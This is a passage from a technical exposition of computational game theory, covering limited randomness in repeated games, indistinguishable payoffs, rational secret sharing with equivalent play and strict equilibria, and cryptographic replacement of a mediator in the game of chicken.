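In each round, her expected payoff in points and the information she gains in bits add up to at least 1. At p = ½ she expects no points but learns a full bit, at p = 0.9 she expects 0.8 points and learns 0.47 bits, and at p = 1 she wins a point and learns nothing. Since she can learn at most 128 bits in total, she can expect to win at least 1,000 − 128 = 872 points. Against a good generator, each early pick eliminates about half of the remaining seeds, so she knows the seed after roughly 128 rounds and wins every round after that.

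The opponent can also be limited to T^k steps, where T is the number of rounds and k is fixed. Under a stronger assumption about what circuits cannot compute, *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* shows that a player needs only a multiple of log T random bits against such opponents. With 1,000 rounds and 40 random bits, the player has about 10^12 possible seeds. An opponent limited to a million steps cannot try them all, but an opponent with 10^15 steps might. This player's own generator may need more time than the opponent has.

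If one-way functions do not exist, efficient opponents can exploit the shortage of randomness too. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* proves this for every repeated two-player zero-sum game. If a player's random bits grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the opponent has an efficient strategy that earns a non-negligible amount more per round than the opponent could guarantee in a single round. The strategy uses Naor and Rothblum's learning algorithm to reconstruct the player's randomness from the moves so far. An unbounded opponent can gain in proportion to the missing randomness, but the proof doesn't show that an efficient one can gain as much.

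No test can run an infinitely repeated game to the end, but discounting limits how much the later rounds matter. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the rounds after the first 200 are together worth at most 0.9^200/0.1, or about 7 × 10^-9 points. The players can therefore use generators for the first 200 rounds and completely predictable moves after that, and the predictable moves add at most that much to what a player can gain by deviating.

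### Huge payoffs and hidden bits

A polynomial-time procedure can output a very large payoff, such as 2^(2n), which has only 2n + 1 binary digits. Psomas and colleagues consider a payoff that equals 2^(2n) with probability 2^-n and 0 otherwise. It is indistinguishable from a constant 0, since its statistical distance from 0 is only 2^-n, but its mean is 2^(2n) × 2^-n = 2^n. At n = 40, the payoff is about 10^24 once in about 10^12 plays, and the mean is about 10^12. The theorem does not guarantee that the two means are close here because the range of payoffs grows faster than any power of n.

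Exponential payoffs can arise in simple games. In another example from Psomas and colleagues, a leader chooses an n-bit string, a follower guesses it, and each correct bit doubles the follower's reward. If the reward starts at 1, random guessing earns 1.5^n on average, because each bit multiplies the expected reward by ½ × 2 + ½ × 1. Suppose the leader replaced coin flips with a generator whose output an efficient test could distinguish from coin flips with advantage 2^-(n/2). Because the reward can be as high as 2^n, the theorem would still allow the follower's expected reward to change by 2^(n/2). Psomas and colleagues address this with pseudo-Nash equilibrium, which compares average payoffs over polynomially many plays. Halpern and colleagues take their payoffs from one finite game, so they stay fixed as n grows.

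Payoffs that nobody can compute efficiently cause a different failure. Suppose Player 1 sends Player 2 a commitment to a bit b, the game ends before Player 1 sends the key, and Player 2 earns b points. The payoff is well defined because the commitment is binding, so the commitment string determines b. The commitment is also hiding, so the outcomes for b = 0 and b = 1 are indistinguishable. Yet Player 2 earns 0 in one case and 1 in the other, the largest difference the range allows. The theorem does not apply because computing this payoff in polynomial time would reveal b and break the commitment scheme.

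Halpern and colleagues' version of the sealed-envelope game avoids the problem. Player 1 commits to a bit b, Player 2 guesses it, and Player 1 then sends either the right key or a wrong one, which is equivalent to destroying the envelope. Player 1 wins only if the key is right and the guess was wrong. If the key is right, Player 2's checking procedure recovers b, which determines who won. If the key is wrong, Player 1 loses regardless of b. Anyone can therefore compute the payoffs efficiently from the completed game. Outcomes in which Player 1 reveals different bits are easy to tell apart, so the theorem no longer requires them to have nearly equal payoffs.

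### Rankings and averages

Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that indistinguishable payoffs rank the same against a third payoff. Suppose one payoff is 1 with probability 2^-n, another is −1 with probability 2^-n, and both are otherwise 0. They are indistinguishable, and their means, 2^-n and −2^-n, differ only negligibly. But a player who compares expected utilities exactly would strictly prefer the first to a sure payoff of 0, and the sure 0 to the second.

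Suppose payoffs satisfy the theorem's conditions and one strategy beats another by at least 1/n^c for every large n. If we replace each with a strategy whose outcomes are indistinguishable from its own, each payoff changes by a negligible amount. Together these changes are smaller than 1/n^c once n is large, so the first replacement still beats the second. Definitions of equilibrium for efficient players therefore allow negligible gains from switching strategies.

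Equal means do not imply indistinguishability. A fair bet of 1 and a fair bet of 10 both have mean 0, but one result is enough to tell them apart with certainty. A player who cares only about the mean is indifferent between them. If the payoff rule instead gives a prize of 1 for winning more than 5, the first bet is worth 0 and the second ½.

Psomas and colleagues use these two comparisons to argue against defining an approximate equilibrium as a profile whose payoffs are indistinguishable from those of an exact equilibrium. Under that definition, the payoffs with positive and negative means would count as equivalent, but the two fair bets, which are equivalent in standard game theory, would not.

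### When the number of outcomes stays small

Kuhn poker has thirty possible outcomes, regardless of the key length of the protocol that deals the cards. On a fixed, finite set of outcomes, two distributions are computationally indistinguishable exactly when their statistical distance is negligible.

To prove it, take one test for each outcome z, which outputs 1 on z and 0 on everything else. Its advantage is |Pr[X_n = z] − Pr[Y_n = z]|. If the two ensembles are computationally indistinguishable, each of these differences has a negligible bound μ_z(n). The statistical distance is half the sum of the differences, so it is at most

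½ Σ_z μ_z(n).

The sum has a fixed number of terms, so it is negligible. The other direction holds for any two ensembles. Neither direction depends on an assumption about hard problems.

This simplifies a definition by Halpern and colleagues of when a cryptographic game represents a finite one. When all players follow strategies taken from the finite game, the definition requires the endings in the two games to be statistically close. When one player deviates, it requires them to be computationally indistinguishable. Both conditions compare distributions over the endings of the same finite game, so the two kinds of closeness are the same here. The condition for deviations is weaker, as Halpern and colleagues say, but only because it lets the matching strategy in the finite game change with n.

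If the tests are circuits, the result also holds when the number of possible outcomes grows at most polynomially in n. For each n, the list of outcomes that are more likely under X_n is short enough to build into a circuit, which can use it to run the best possible test. A single program can do nearly as well if it can sample both ensembles efficiently, because it can estimate the list from its own samples.

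The example of 1,000 rounds of matching pennies has only 1,001 possible totals. If the assumption about the generator covers circuits, then against an efficient opponent the distribution of totals is within 2^-40 of the distribution with true coins. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would have almost no chance of telling the generator from true coins if they saw only the final total. If they saw all 1,000 picks, they could search for a seed that produces them.

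The computational test therefore accepts new equivalences only when the number of possible outcomes grows faster than any fixed power of n. The number of possible transcripts, which record all the messages in a protocol, usually grows this fast. So does the number of possible *views*, which consist of a player's inputs, random coins and received messages. A commitment string of n bits has up to 2^n possible values. Hardness assumptions can still affect a game with only a few endings, because players read transcripts before they move. In the envelope game, suppose Player 1 commits to a random bit and always opens the commitment. An efficient Player 2 then wins with probability negligibly close to one half, whereas an unbounded Player 2 can read the bit and win every time.

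### Games that short conversations cannot tell apart

Tests can also be limited in what they look at rather than in how long they run. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study games in which Alice and Bob each make a private observation and exchange some bits. Charlie sees only these messages and then chooses an action. All three receive the same reward, between −1 and 1. For example, Alice and Bob could be drones that each see part of a scene, and Charlie could be their command centre.

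Bedaywi and colleagues compare two games with the same observations and actions but different rewards. The possible observations form a table with a row for each of Alice's and a column for each of Bob's. A test consists of a set of rows R, a set of columns C and an action a. It measures how much expected reward comes from taking a whenever the observations fall in the rectangle R × C. The two games are *ε-indistinguishable* if this amount differs by at most ε between them for every test.

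The payoff difference between two such games depends on how long Alice and Bob talk. Each bit depends on only one person's observation, so it splits the current rectangle into at most two smaller ones. After k bits there are at most 2^k rectangles, and Charlie takes a single action on each. Every rectangle contributes at most ε to the difference, so the expected reward of a k-bit protocol differs between the games by at most ε·2^k.

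Bedaywi and colleagues also use an inequality about matrices to prove a bound of 4Kε√(m·2^k), where m is the number of actions and K ≈ 1.7 is Grothendieck's constant. They group the rectangles by action and represent each action as a table with ones where Charlie takes it and zeros elsewhere. If an action has d rectangles, the inequality limits its contribution to 4Kε√d instead of εd. Adding these limits over all the actions gives the bound. The table below shows both bounds for ε = 10^-6 and four actions.

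| Bits exchanged | ε·2^k | 4Kε√(m·2^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 1,074 | 0.45 |

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a bound above 2 is useless. The transfer theorem avoids this exponential dependence on the length of the conversation because a polynomial-time test can run an entire efficient protocol. Here a test checks one rectangle at a time, and describing a protocol may take exponentially many rectangles.

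Bedaywi and colleagues use ε-indistinguishability to replace a large game with a smaller one, because searching for a good protocol in the large game is hard. Alice must pick a subset of her observations even to choose a rule for sending one bit, and 100 observations have 2^100 subsets. In a smaller game, Alice and Bob could report everything they see, but a report takes about 1/ε^2 bits, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.1 this is 100 bits, and the first bound becomes 0.1 × 2^100. Reducing ε lengthens the reports and makes the bound worse.

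They avoid this problem by building the smaller game from averages. They choose about 1/ε^2 sets of Alice's observations and as many of Bob's, then give all observation pairs that belong to the same sets the average of their original rewards. If Alice and Bob report only which sets their observations belong to, their protocol has exactly the same payoff in both games, however long the report is.

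This protocol does almost as well as the best k-bit protocol. Moving the k-bit protocol from the original game to the averaged one lowers its payoff by at most ε·2^k. In the averaged game, reporting all the set memberships does at least as well, because the rewards there depend on nothing else. Moving the reporting protocol back to the original game loses nothing. With ε = δ/2^k, the reporting protocol therefore comes within δ of the best k-bit protocol and uses on the order of 4^k/δ^2 bits. When there are few actions, the second bound reduces this to the order of m·2^k/δ^2. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find an optimal protocol that uses fewer than 2^(k−2) bits, where k is the length of the shortest optimal one.

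## Equivalent play: following a protocol as the other player sees it

A protocol prescribes a program for each player, but the other players see only the messages that the program sends. A player might run a different program that does useless extra computation, takes its random choices from a pseudorandom generator instead of true coins, or sends stray messages after the protocol has ended. In *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache (2010) want to count all such programs as following the protocol. Their definition of *equivalent play* does this by applying the computational test to the other player's view.

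They needed the definition for *rational secret sharing*, in which selfish players each hold a piece of a secret and decide whether to reveal it.

### Sharing a secret among selfish players

In secret sharing, a dealer splits a secret into shares so that any t players can reconstruct it, while fewer than t learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir's scheme hides the secret in a polynomial of degree t − 1, which for t = 2 is a line. Suppose the dealer calculates modulo 11, the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 2. Players 1, 2 and 3 receive the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 0 and 2. Any two players can use their shares to find the line and its height at zero, which is the secret. A single player knows only one point, and for every possible secret there is a line through that point.

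Shamir's scheme assumes that at least t players are willing to pool their shares. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume instead that all players want above all to learn the secret and, as a second priority, want as few others as possible to learn it. Suppose the three players in the example announce their shares simultaneously, and consider Player 1's choice:

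- If both of the others announce, everybody learns the secret whatever Player 1 does.
- If only Player 2 announces, Player 1 learns the secret either way, but by staying silent keeps Player 2 from learning it.
- If neither announces, Player 1 cannot learn the secret, and announcing would give it to both of the others.

Silence is never worse than announcing and is sometimes better, so announcing is *weakly dominated*. It is still a Nash equilibrium for all three to announce, because a player gains nothing by staying silent when the other two announce. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, note that announcing is not even a Nash equilibrium when the players need every share. In a two-player example where both shares are needed, a player's payoff is U+ = 3 if only that player learns the secret, U = 2 if both learn it, and U− = 0 if that player does not learn it. If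 Player 2 announces, Player 1 earns 2 by announcing and 3 by staying silent.

### A known last round

Spreading the exchange over many rounds does not help if everybody knows an upper limit on the number of rounds. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, because the others have no later round in which to respond. Once the players expect silence in the last round, the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague formalize this argument by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. They conclude that no protocol with a commonly known time limit both survives the deletions and lets anybody learn the secret. The proof is harder than this sketch suggests, because whether a strategy is dominated depends on which strategies remain after earlier deletions. Halpern and Teague therefore had to work out in detail which strategies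 disappear at each step. Psomas and colleagues later apply pseudo-equilibrium to the same game.

Their protocol makes the end unpredictable. In each round, each of three players secretly sets a bit to 1 with probability α, and they exchange masked messages that reveal only whether the number of ones is odd. If it is odd, every player with a 1 should announce a share. A player with a 1 then knows that the other two bits are either both 1 or both 0. If both are 1, a player who withholds the share is the only one to learn the secret. If both are 0, the others notice the missing share and stop for good, and nobody learns the secret. With α = ½ the two cases are equally likely, so withholding has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. The protocol takes 1/α³ = 8 rounds on average.

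Halpern and Teague also claimed that two players cannot solve the problem even with an unpredictable end. According to Gordon and Katz, the proof appears to be correct but relies on the unnecessary assumption that the dealer sends only valid shares. In Gordon and Katz's two-player protocol, the dealer sends shares of the real secret with probability β in each round, and otherwise sends shares of a value that both players will recognise as fake once they reconstruct it. If one player withholds a share, the other never cooperates again. Withholding therefore has an expected utility of βU+ + (1 − β)U−, or 3β in the example, so cooperating is better as long as β is below 2/3.

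This protocol requires simultaneous announcements, because a player who spoke second could read the other's share and then stop. It also needs the dealer in every round, or a resource-intensive joint computation in the dealer's place. Fuchsbauer and colleagues remove both requirements.

### The definition

Let Π be a two-player protocol that prescribes the program σ_1 for Player 1 and σ_2 for Player 2. Suppose Player 1 runs some other program ρ_1 while Player 2 runs σ_2. The definition compares two versions of Player 2's view:

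- The *prescribed view* comes from a run in which both players follow Π. It consists of the information that the dealer gave Player 2, Player 2's random coins, and the messages that Player 1 sent before writing down an output.
- The *actual view* comes from a run in which Player 1 uses ρ_1. A procedure T reads everything that Player 1 has seen, chooses a cut-off point and deletes the messages that Player 1 sent after it. The view consists of the dealer's information, Player 2's coins and the remaining messages.

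The program ρ_1 *yields equivalent play*, written ρ_1 ≈ Π, if there is a PPT procedure T such that, for every PPT distinguisher D,

|Pr[D(1^n, actual view) = 1] − Pr[D(1^n, prescribed view) = 1]|

is negligible. The same T has to work against every distinguisher. The definition for a deviating Player 2 is the same with the roles exchanged.

The cut-off exists because no protocol can force players to send correct messages once they have what they want. In the fake-round protocol described below, Player 1 is sure of the secret before sending one final message, and by then Player 2 has received enough to output the secret too. Omitting that message changes nobody's payoff, but if the comparison included it, a distinguisher would detect its absence and the omission would count as a deviation.

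The prescribed program marks where to cut the record by writing its output, but a deviating program may write its output at some other time or not at all, so the definition lets T choose where to cut. This does not make real deviations count as equivalent, because T can delete messages but not add or change them. If ρ_1 quits in the first round, a distinguisher can detect that messages are missing. If ρ_1 sends an invalid message halfway through, T can either leave the message in for a distinguisher to detect or cut the record there, which makes it too short.

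Kol and Naor (2008), in *Games For Exchanging Information*, instead handle the end of a protocol by assumption. They compare the prescribed strategy only with "linger avoiding" strategies, in which a player quits immediately after learning the secret.

### What counts as the same play

Katz (2008), in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, had already proposed an exact version of equivalent play, in which two strategies are equivalent if they prescribe the same moves at every history that can occur when everybody follows the protocol. Fuchsbauer and colleagues require indistinguishable views instead of identical moves. A strategy that uses pseudorandom coins can then still count as equivalent, because efficient processing preserves indistinguishability.

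Player 1's behaviour towards other opponents does not matter either. A program that follows the protocol but sends nonsense after receiving an invalid message still yields equivalent play, because a Player 2 running σ_2 never sends one. Equivalent play is much weaker in this respect than realization equivalence, which requires the same endings against every opponent.

Player 1's private computation and output can also differ, so equivalent play does not guarantee the same payoff. Player 1 could send all the right messages and then output the wrong secret, which would lower the payoff in the example from 2 to 0. Fuchsbauer and colleagues count players as having learned the secret only if they output it. They chose this rule partly because a player with limited computing power may have information that determines the secret but be unable to work it out. Partial information also counts under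 this rule, since anything that improves a player's guess raises the expected payoff.

### When every detectable deviation has a cost

In a computational Nash equilibrium, no PPT deviation gains more than a negligible amount, but a player may be able to deviate without losing anything. The three players who all announce their shares are in equilibrium even though each of them could stay silent without lowering their own payoff. A *strict* Nash equilibrium rules this out by requiring every other strategy to have a lower payoff. No program can meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because adding a useless step gives a different program with the same payoff. A definition of strictness therefore needs a rule for which programs count as different, and equivalent play provides that rule.

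Fuchsbauer and colleagues say that Π induces a *computational strict Nash equilibrium* if it induces a computational Nash equilibrium and, for every PPT strategy σ_1′ of Player 1 that does not yield equivalent play, there is a c > 0 such that

u_1(σ_1, σ_2) ≥ u_1(σ_1′, σ_2) + 1/n^c for infinitely many n.

The same must hold for Player 2. The exponent c has to depend on the strategy, because a player may deviate with a probability of only 1/n^5, and the expected loss is then at most on the order of 1/n^5.

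No protocol could meet the requirement if "for infinitely many n" were strengthened to "for every large n". For example, a program could follow the protocol when n is even and quit at once when n is odd. This program does not yield equivalent play, because a distinguisher can detect it at every odd n, but it loses nothing when n is even.

A protocol fails the test if a player loses something by deviating at even n but nothing by deviating at odd n. A program that deviates at every n satisfies the condition, since it loses something infinitely often, but a program that deviates only at odd n is also detectable and never loses anything. The same argument works for any set of values of n that an efficient program can recognise. A protocol that allows deviation without loss at some values of n could therefore pass only if no efficient program can recognise those values.

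*Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) treats harmless deviations differently. Players can send stray messages that the recipients ignore, so the protocol is not strict in the ordinary sense. It satisfies a weaker condition, that any deviation which changes another player's payoff lowers the deviator's own. This condition allows deviations that do not affect anyone else's payoff, whereas equivalent play allows deviations that the other player cannot see. Equivalent play would not allow a stray message sent in the middle of the protocol, because the recipient sees it.

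### Fake rounds and one real round

The protocol of Fuchsbauer and colleagues also hides one real round among fake ones, but the players learn which round was real only in the following round. The dealer takes part only at the start.

The main tool is a *verifiable random function*. Its values look random to anyone without the secret key, but the owner of the key can prove that a value is correct. For each input, only one value and one proof pass the check. Player 1 receives the keys to two such functions, F_1 and G_1, and Player 2 receives the keys to F_2 and G_2. Each player can check the other's values but cannot compute them.

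The dealer picks r, the number of the real round, so that each round has probability β of being the real one if no earlier round was. Player 1 receives a masked secret, s ⊕ F_2(r), and a signal, G_2(r + 1). Player 2 receives s ⊕ F_1(r) and G_1(r + 1). The symbol ⊕ means adding two strings bit by bit without carrying, so adding the same mask a second time removes it.

Round i then proceeds as follows:

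1. Player 2 sends F_2(i) and G_2(i) with proofs.
2. If G_2(i) matches Player 1's signal, the previous round was the real one. Player 1 outputs the candidate from that round, sends one last reply and halts.
3. Otherwise, Player 1 adds F_2(i) to the masked secret to obtain a new candidate, and replies with F_1(i), G_1(i) and their proofs.
4. Player 2 checks the signal and computes a candidate in the same way.

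If a message is missing or a proof fails, the player who notices stops and outputs the candidate from the previous round. Before the first round, both players pick a random candidate.

As an example, suppose the secret is the single bit 1, the real round is the third, and F_2 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the first four rounds. Player 1's masked secret is then 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

| Round | F_2(i) | Player 1's candidate | Signal matches? |
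|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 (real) | 1 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 0 | none | Yes, so output 1 |

The candidate in round 2 is correct by luck, and Player 1 cannot know that the candidate in round 3 is correct for a better reason.

When should Player 1 stop? Stopping when the signal arrives gains nothing, because Player 2 received F_1(r) in the previous round and will output the secret too. The alternative is to stop earlier, after reading Player 2's message but before replying. With probability β this is the real round, and Player 1 earns at most 3. Otherwise the candidate is no better than a coin toss, which is worth at most ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Stopping early is therefore worth at most

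3β + 1.5(1 − β) = 1.5 + 1.5β,

which is less than 2 when β is below 1/3. With β = 1/4, stopping early is worth at most 1.875. The real round is then on average the fourth, and the protocol ends one round later.

Player 1 earns the full 3 only if Player 2's last candidate is wrong. Even for a one-bit secret, where that candidate could otherwise easily be right, Player 1 can make it almost certainly wrong by computing F_1 in advance and stopping just before a long run of values that differ from the last one sent. The limit of 1/3 is therefore nearly tight.

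In general, a random guess at a secret with |S| equally likely values is worth U_random = U+/|S| + (1 − 1/|S|)U−. Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove that the protocol induces a computational strict Nash equilibrium if β is positive and

U > βU+ + (1 − β)U_random.

A ten-bit secret has 1,024 possible values, so a guess is worth only about 0.003, and β can be almost 2/3, as in Gordon and Katz's protocol. If a guess were worth more than U, no β would work, and players would rather guess than take part.

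The calculation assumes that Player 1 cannot test candidates. If the secret opened a lock, Player 1 could try each candidate on it before replying and would always stop in the real round. Fuchsbauer and colleagues note that this problem is unavoidable unless messages are simultaneous, in which case their own protocol tolerates such outside information.

A player with unlimited computing power could also find the real round in advance by reconstructing Player 2's keys and computing G_2 until a value matched the signal. Kol and Naor prove that this kind of weakness is general. If the shares come from a finite set, no protocol is strict against unbounded players, because play can reach a point at which everybody knows that the next messages will reveal the secret to all, and nobody then has a reason to send them. Kol and Naor's scheme avoids this with shares of unlimited length. Fuchsbauer and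 colleagues limit the players to polynomial time, so their shares need only be as long as the secret plus a fixed multiple of n. Kol and Naor object that cooperation based on cryptography can fail by backward induction from the distant round by which players could have broken the cryptography.

### Hidden signals

Equivalent play does not by itself prevent players who seem to follow a protocol from using its messages to communicate secretly, for instance to organise a coalition. Suppose a protocol with several players requires Player 1 to send everybody a random string. Player 1 could instead send everybody an encrypted note meant for an accomplice. If the note looks random to anyone without the key, Player 2's view is indistinguishable from the prescribed one, and Player 1 is still following the protocol under the definition.

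Strictness closes this channel by leaving a player, roughly speaking, only one legal message at each point. Suppose a protocol has a player choose at random between two messages. By always sending one of them, the player can earn at least as much on average as by choosing at random. A distinguisher can detect this deviation, but it does not lower the player's payoff, so the protocol is not a computational strict Nash equilibrium.

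The fake-round protocol has this property because each input to a verifiable random function has a single acceptable value and proof. Any other message counts as quitting, and with β = 1/4 a player who quits in the first round gives up at least 0.125. Earlier protocols that prevented hidden signals needed physical aids such as sealed envelopes and ballot boxes, or special communication networks.

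Fuchsbauer and colleagues extend the protocol to larger groups, where it withstands coalitions of up to t − 1 players if exactly t take part. With more than t participants, a coalition could recognise the real round as it happened, because the unmasked points would all lie on one polynomial of degree t − 1 only in that round. The dealer therefore prepares a separate copy of the protocol for each possible number of participants. *Cryptographic Rational Secret Sharing Schemes over General Networks* adapts the delayed signal to networks in which players must relay one another's messages and might alter them. In one version, the sender sends copies of a message along several separate paths, and the recipient quits if the copies differ.

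### Trembles

A player may also worry that the others will make mistakes, which game theorists call *trembles*. Katz illustrates the problem with a game in which Player 1 picks A or B while Player 2 picks A′, B′ or C′. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff first.

| Player 2's choice | Payoffs if Player 1 picks A | Payoffs if Player 1 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A′ | 10 and 2 | 10 and 0 |
| B′ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
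| C′ | 0 and 1 | 100 and 100 |

The pair (A, A′) is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not stable under trembles, which are small chances that a player chooses the wrong action by mistake. If Player 2 plays C′ by mistake with probability 0.01, Player 1 earns 9.9 from A and 10.9 from B. The pair (B, C′) is stable because both players' choices remain optimal under small trembles. Katz suggested requiring this stability for secret sharing because it excludes the protocol in which everybody announces a share. In that protocol, a player does better by staying silent if there is any chance that exactly t − 1 of the others will announce.

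The computational version uses equivalent play again. A strategy ρ_2 is *δ-close* to σ_2 if Player 2 follows σ_2 with probability 1 − δ and some arbitrary PPT strategy with probability δ. A computational Nash equilibrium is *stable with respect to trembles* if there is a function δ(n), larger than 1/n^c for some c and all large n, with the following property. For every PPT strategy ρ_2 that is δ-close to σ_2 and every PPT strategy ρ_1 of Player 1, some PPT strategy σ_1′ that yields equivalent play satisfies

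u_1(ρ_1, ρ_2) ≤ u_1(σ_1′, ρ_2) + a negligible amount.

The same must hold with the players exchanged.

The definition cannot require the prescribed program σ_1 itself to be the best reply. Suppose that, with probability δ, Player 2 sends Player 1 everything the dealer provided. A program for Player 1 that handles this case can compute the secret at once, while σ_1 would ignore the data or treat it as an invalid message. When Player 2 follows the protocol, the other program sends exactly the prescribed messages, so it yields equivalent play. Stability requires only that no strategy does noticeably better than every program that outwardly follows the protocol until the other player departs from it.

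The condition on β that makes the fake-round protocol strict also makes it stable. With β = 1/4 and δ = 0.01, quitting in the first round lowers Player 1's expected payoff by at least 0.99 × 0.125, or about 0.124, in the cases where Player 2 follows the protocol. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 3, the cases where Player 2 trembles can raise it by at most 0.01 × 3 = 0.03.

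## Computational Nash equilibrium and the replacement of a mediator

The fake-round protocol works only for players with limited computing power, because an unbounded player could find the real round in advance. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, defined an equilibrium for such limited players. They wanted to let two players who can only talk to each other do as well as two who receive private advice from a trusted mediator.

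### The definition

A profile σ is a *computational Nash equilibrium* if every player's strategy is PPT and, for every player i and every PPT strategy σ_i′ of that player, there is a negligible function μ such that

u_i(σ_i′, σ_−i) ≤ u_i(σ) + μ(n) for every n.

Computational Nash equilibrium differs from ordinary Nash equilibrium in that it considers only deviations that an efficient program can carry out, and it allows such a deviation to gain a negligible amount. Halpern and colleagues define it for a *computational game*, a sequence of games, one for each n, with the same players, moves of polynomial length and payoffs computable in polynomial time. A deviation breaks the equilibrium if, for some constant c, it gains more than 1/n^c at infinitely many values of n.

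*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) illustrates both changes with a small game. Player 1 picks an n-bit string x and sends f(x), where f is a one-way permutation. Player 2 replies with a string z, winning 1 from Player 1 if z = x and losing 1 otherwise. An unbounded Player 2 can always find x, so Player 2 wins in every ordinary Nash equilibrium. If both players must be efficient, picking their strings at random is a computational Nash equilibrium. Player 1 cannot do better against a random guess, and Player 2 has only a negligible probability of inverting f on a random x.

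Player 2 can do slightly better than guess, however, by computing f on some candidate strings and comparing the results with Player 1's message. At n = 100, trying a million candidates raises the chance of winning from about 8 × 10^-31 to about 8 × 10^-25, and trying two million doubles that. No efficient program is best, because any program that sometimes fails would win more often if it also checked its answer and tried one more string when the answer was wrong.

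If the definition allowed no gain at all, this game would have no equilibrium. Player 2 could improve any program that sometimes lost, so in equilibrium Player 2 would have to win every time. But then Player 1 could gain by switching to a random x, because any efficient program almost always loses against one.

Dodis and colleagues allow the function μ to depend on the deviation. A program for Player 2 can store all the answers for one value of n in a table, just as a distinguisher can, so no single negligible function could bound every program's gain at every n.

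Whether a profile is a computational Nash equilibrium also depends on the size of the payoffs. If all the payoffs in the nth game were below 2^-n, every gain from deviating would be negligible, so every efficient profile would be a computational Nash equilibrium.

### Advice in the game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or dares the other to swerve. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff first.

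| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and earns 5 while the other swerves and earns 1. In the third, each player flips their own fair coin to choose a move. Either move then earns 2.5 on average, and the players crash a quarter of the time. They could avoid crashes by flipping one coin in public to decide who dares, and each would then earn 3 on average.

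A mediator can do better still. Suppose the mediator picks one of three pairs of moves with equal probability (both swerve, only Player 1 dares, or only Player 2 dares) and tells each player privately what to do. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 5 and disobeying earns 4. A player who hears "swerve" knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or dare. Obeying earns ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, and daring earns ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, so disobeying gains nothing. Each player earns (4 + 5 + 1)/3 = 10/3 on average.

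Robert Aumann introduced the general concept of *correlated equilibrium* in 1974. It is a probability distribution over combinations of moves such that no player who is told only their own move has a reason to deviate from it if the others follow theirs.

The advice has to be private, because a player who knew that both had been told to swerve would dare and earn 5 instead of 4. The mediator also can't recommend that both swerve more than a third of the time. Let p be the probability of that recommendation and q the probability that Player 1 is told to swerve and Player 2 to dare. Player 1 obeys "swerve" only if 4p + q is at least 5p, so q must be at least p. By symmetry, the probability that Player 1 is told to dare and Player 2 to swerve must also be at least p. These three probabilities add up to at most 1, so p is at most 1/3.

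### Why ordinary conversation falls short

Dodis and colleagues ask whether two players can achieve the same result without a mediator by talking before they move. They study an *extended game*, in which the players first exchange messages and then move simultaneously. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that they don't commit the players to any move and the payoffs depend only on the final moves.

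Imre Bárány had shown that two unbounded players cannot go beyond averages of Nash equilibria in this way. Each message depends only on the sender's private coins and the conversation so far. Given the full conversation, Player 1's coins therefore reveal nothing more about what Player 2 will do, and vice versa. Each player's move must be a best reply to the other's odds given the conversation, so every conversation ends in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The players can use the conversation to select one of these equilibria, as they could with a public coin, but in chicken the average of their two payoffs cannot exceed 3. Bárány's protocol for replacing a mediator needs at least four players.

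This argument assumes that players can work out each other's odds from the conversation. If the conversation contains encrypted messages, they may have all the information they need and still be unable to compute the odds. Dodis and colleagues prove that if secure two-party protocols exist, then for every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, the extended game has a computational Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs.

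### A protocol in place of the mediator

The players need to pick a random entry from a public list of pairs so that each learns only their own half. In the game of chicken, the list is (swerve, dare), (dare, swerve), (swerve, swerve). Dodis and colleagues call this problem *correlated element selection*, and they solve it with encryption that anyone can *blind*. Blinding turns an encryption of a message m into a fresh random encryption of m + m′, for any chosen m′, and requires knowing neither m nor the key.

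Goldwasser and Micali's encryption has this property. With N = 15, the codes for 0 are 1 and 4, and the codes for 1 are 2 and 8. Multiplying by a code for 0 gives a code for the same bit, as in 2 × 4 = 8. Multiplying by a code for 1 flips the bit, as in 2 × 8 = 16, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 15, and 1 is a code for 0.

Write 0 for swerve and 1 for dare. Player 1 has the decryption key, and both players know the encryption key.

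1. Player 1 shuffles the three pairs, encrypts all six bits separately and sends the result.
2. Player 2 picks one of the three encrypted pairs at random. Player 2 turns its first half into a fresh code for the same bit, adds a random bit β to its second half, and sends both codes back.
3. Player 1 decrypts the first code and obtains Player 1's advice. Player 1 also decrypts the second code and sends the resulting bit to Player 2.
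4. Player 2 removes β and obtains Player 2's advice.

Suppose the shuffled list is (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), and Player 2 picks the second pair and draws β = 1. Player 1 decrypts the first code as 1 and will dare. The second code decrypts to 0 + 1 = 1, but Player 1 learns nothing from this because β was random. Player 2 removes β, obtains 0 and will swerve.

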